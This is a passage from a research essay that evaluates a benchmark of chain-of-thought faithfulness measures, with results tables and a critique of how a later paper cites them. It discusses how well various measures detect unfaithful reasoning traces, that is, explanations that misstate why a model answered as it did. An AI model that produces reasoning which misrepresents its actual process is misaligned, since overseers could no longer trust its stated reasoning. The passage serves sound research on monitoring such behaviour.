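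| Measure and condition, Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens, main experiment | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Filler tokens, binary | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.495 |
| Filler tokens, MEMIT | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not run |
| Filler tokens, model-written explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Early answering, main experiment | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.468 |
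| Early answering, binary | 0.496 | 0.501 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Early answering, MEMIT | 0.485 | 0.227 | 0.488 | not run |
| Early answering, model-written explanations | 0.505 | 0.598 | 0.501 | 0.485 |

The benchmark itself caused some of these drops. MEMIT's edits mostly failed on fact-checking, so no measure could have done well there. But on object counting, MEMIT's edits worked better than in-context edits, and the filler tokens measure still fell to chance. On the analogy task, the early answering measure gave the unfaithful explanation a higher faithfulness score in about three quarters of pairs.

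With model-written explanations, paraphrasing had the most wins and filler tokens came third among the five chain-of-thought measures. Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between synthetic and model-written explanations were not statistically significant. This is only weakly reassuring, because the leading measure drops from 0.828 to 0.485 on the task where the edits worked best.

The comparison across model sizes also gives little support for the filler-token measure. It used instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests. At 7 billion parameters, the fact-checking score was 0.578 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.828 for the base model. From 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.934 to 0.218 on analogies but rose from 0.663 to 0.903 on object counting.

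### What the benchmark leaves out

The synthetic explanations are mostly a sentence or two long, and the models date from 2024 and don't write long reasoning. The unfaithful explanations are also unusual because they state a fact that conflicts with the edit. A trace that leaves out a hint, or that justifies an answer the model had already reached, may contain no such conflict, so a measure that does well on these explanations could still fail to detect that the trace is unfaithful.

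The benchmark also can't evaluate tests that require a new explanation after the question changes, because the prepared pair would no longer apply. Zaman and Srivastava give this as the reason for leaving out Counterfactual Edits, a test that inserts words into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions them. The same reason would exclude the hint test.

They don't test attention maps or activation patching, so their results don't show how either compares with text edits. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, propose a faithfulness measure based on activation patching. They consider it a promising improvement because it accounts for internal computation and avoids off-distribution text. Testing it on pairs like the Berlin and London explanations would be a useful next step, at least for fact-checking.

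### A later citation of the ranking

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *CASE* that Zaman and Srivastava's study shows filler tokens and early answering to be "among the most reliable metrics for CoT faithfulness". They use this claim to justify choosing the two as their main text-based measures.

This claim accurately describes the results for filler tokens in the main table of the later version. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, also reports that filler tokens performed best overall. Zaman and Srivastava also write there that performance varied across tasks and models and that the field needs more robust measures. The earlier version, which reported a score of 0.280 for Gemma, would not have supported the claim.

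The case for early answering is weaker. It came second among the chain-of-thought measures, but these were weak as a group, so its rank doesn't show that it is reliable. It won only 18 of 32 comparisons and scored below 0.5 on multi-hop reasoning with both models.

The studies also used different versions of the measures. As Wang and colleagues describe it, their filler test checks whether the answer changes, which is the binary form that scored 0.444 to 0.500 with Qwen. Their early-answering score is Lanham and colleagues' area over the curve, whereas Zaman and Srivastava cut the reasoning once and measured the fall in confidence. Zaman and Srivastava's favourable results therefore can't be carried over to either measure as Wang and colleagues use it.

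The choice matters because CASE trains the model to follow whatever reasoning it is given, and then blocks the answer tokens from attending to the question. Wang and colleagues report that this improves faithfulness by an average of 37 per cent over the strongest competing methods. If the block stays in place during the filler test, the answer tokens can get information about the question only from the activations at the dots. Many answers would then change, even if the original reasoning was a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

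Wang and colleagues define reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer only through the reasoning, so they want the answer to depend more on the reasoning. They also report two other causal measures, one that swaps in different reasoning and one that swaps in a different question. These suit their definition better than citing the benchmark does, because the benchmark tested whether a measure can detect an explanation that states the wrong reason.
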